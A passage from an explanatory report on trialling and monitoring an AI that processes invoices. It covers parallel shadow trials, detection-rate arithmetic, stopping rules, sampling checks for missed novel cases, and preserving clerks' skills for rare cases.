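The department has already seen the held-out types, so to test the AI on cases that are new to everyone, it can let the AI process incoming invoices but not pay them. Clerks process the same invoices as usual, without seeing the AI's answers, which might influence their own.

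A third person checks every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, since the clerk and the AI can make the same mistake. This also gives the clerks' own error rate, which the department must know to count only the failures the AI adds.

The length of the trial depends on how close the AI's detection rate is to the break-even point. About 60 novel invoices arrive each month. If the AI flags 58 of the first 60, its detection rate is probably at least 88%, and one month may be enough. If it flags 54, the rate could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, so using the AI could bring either a clear loss or a healthy gain. If it kept flagging 90%, the department would need about 300 novel invoices, or five months of parallel running, to be reasonably sure that the true rate exceeds 86%.

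The department should leave the AI's instructions and the underlying model unchanged during the trial. If it corrects the instructions after each failure, it will improve the AI but will no longer know which version the results apply to. It can save the corrections for a second trial.

### Limits and stopping rules

The department could start by handing over only invoices that come from known suppliers, have an order number, list an unchanged bank account and are below a fixed amount.

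Koopman and Widen point out that safety standards often leave a human operator to enforce such limits, such as a pilot who avoids flying in extreme weather. A system without an operator must not start outside its limits, and must respond safely if events push it outside them midway. For invoices, an ordinary program could compare the bank account with the supplier's record before every payment and send any change to a clerk, however confident the AI is. This check would catch a payment to the bankrupt supplier's new account, but not one to the old account after the AI had ignored the notice. The department would need another rule that sends any notice about a supplier's legal status to a clerk.

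Limiting the amount also makes failures cheaper. If the average unflagged failure cost $100 instead of $500, using an AI with 80% detection would gain $3.02 per invoice instead of losing $1.78, assuming the same novelty rate and savings.

Managers should set the stopping rules before launch, before anyone depends on the savings. With 1,000 invoices a month and a detection rate of 90%, the department should expect about six unflagged failures a month, and it starts to lose money at nine. If it stops the AI at nine failures, then even when the AI is working as planned, chance alone will trigger a stop in about 15% of months. Raising the limit to 12 cuts that to 2%. But if the detection rate fell to 80%, the department would reach the limit of 12 in only about half of months, compared with 85% for the limit of nine.

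Some failures, such as a large payment to the wrong account, justify an immediate stop. The department also needs to limit how many flagged invoices can wait for a clerk, so that a surge does not overwhelm the staff, as happened during the San Francisco blackout.

### Monitoring after launch

Once the AI is making payments, the department can easily count the invoices it flags but not the novel ones it misses. If the AI detects 90% of novel invoices, only six of the roughly 946 unflagged invoices each month are novel. A random check of 100 unflagged invoices would miss all six about half the time. Clerks will find more if they focus on new suppliers, unusual amounts and recent changes to bank details. They should still check some invoices at random, because a new kind of case may have none of these features. Suppliers' complaints and reversed payments also reveal failures, though often weeks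 later.

The department can keep its estimate of the missing mass up to date by continuing to label a sample of invoices. Imenkamp and colleagues show that a program can update the counts of types seen once and types seen twice as each event arrives, without recounting the whole record. They warn that a small sample may by chance contain no types seen only once, and so appear complete. A department that labels only 20 invoices a week should therefore combine several weeks before drawing a conclusion.

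People have to assign these labels for at least part of the sample because the AI may classify a novel invoice as a familiar type.

A rise in flagged invoices can mean that more novel cases are arriving or that the AI has become more cautious. The department can tell these apart by running the AI on the same set of held-out invoices every month and after each change to the model or its instructions. If the AI flags the same share of that set as before but a larger share of incoming invoices, the work has probably changed. This test works only if the held-out invoices stay out of the AI's instructions, because otherwise they are no longer unfamiliar.

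### Keeping people able to handle rare cases

Clerks may become worse at handling rare cases when the AI takes over most of the work. A type of invoice that makes up one in 1,500 arrives about every six weeks. If the AI learns to handle nine in 10 of these, the clerks will see one only every 15 months. They will also get less practice with ordinary invoices, and that practice is how they learned what a normal one looks like.

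There is little direct evidence of how quickly such skills fade. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong with AI agents in 2,078 job tasks. About a fifth concerned the loss of workers' skills or their ability to oversee the agent, mostly in jobs where the agent assists a worker instead of replacing one. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample of scenarios from their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The study did not measure whether workers actually lost skills.

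Even a moderate loss of skill would matter. If lack of practice raised the cost of handling a flagged invoice from $10 to $30, the gain under the formula at 90% detection would fall from $1.16 to $0.08. Clerks who had forgotten how to deal with a supplier's bankruptcy might also make the wrong payment even after the AI had correctly flagged the notice.

As a precaution, the department could have clerks process a random 5% of invoices without the AI. Forgoing the gain of $1.16 on each of those invoices would cost about six cents per invoice overall. Running the AI on the same invoices without letting it pay them would also continue the comparison from the trial. A random 5% contains only about three novel invoices a month, so the department could add old rare cases as exercises, including some that nobody has seen for a year.
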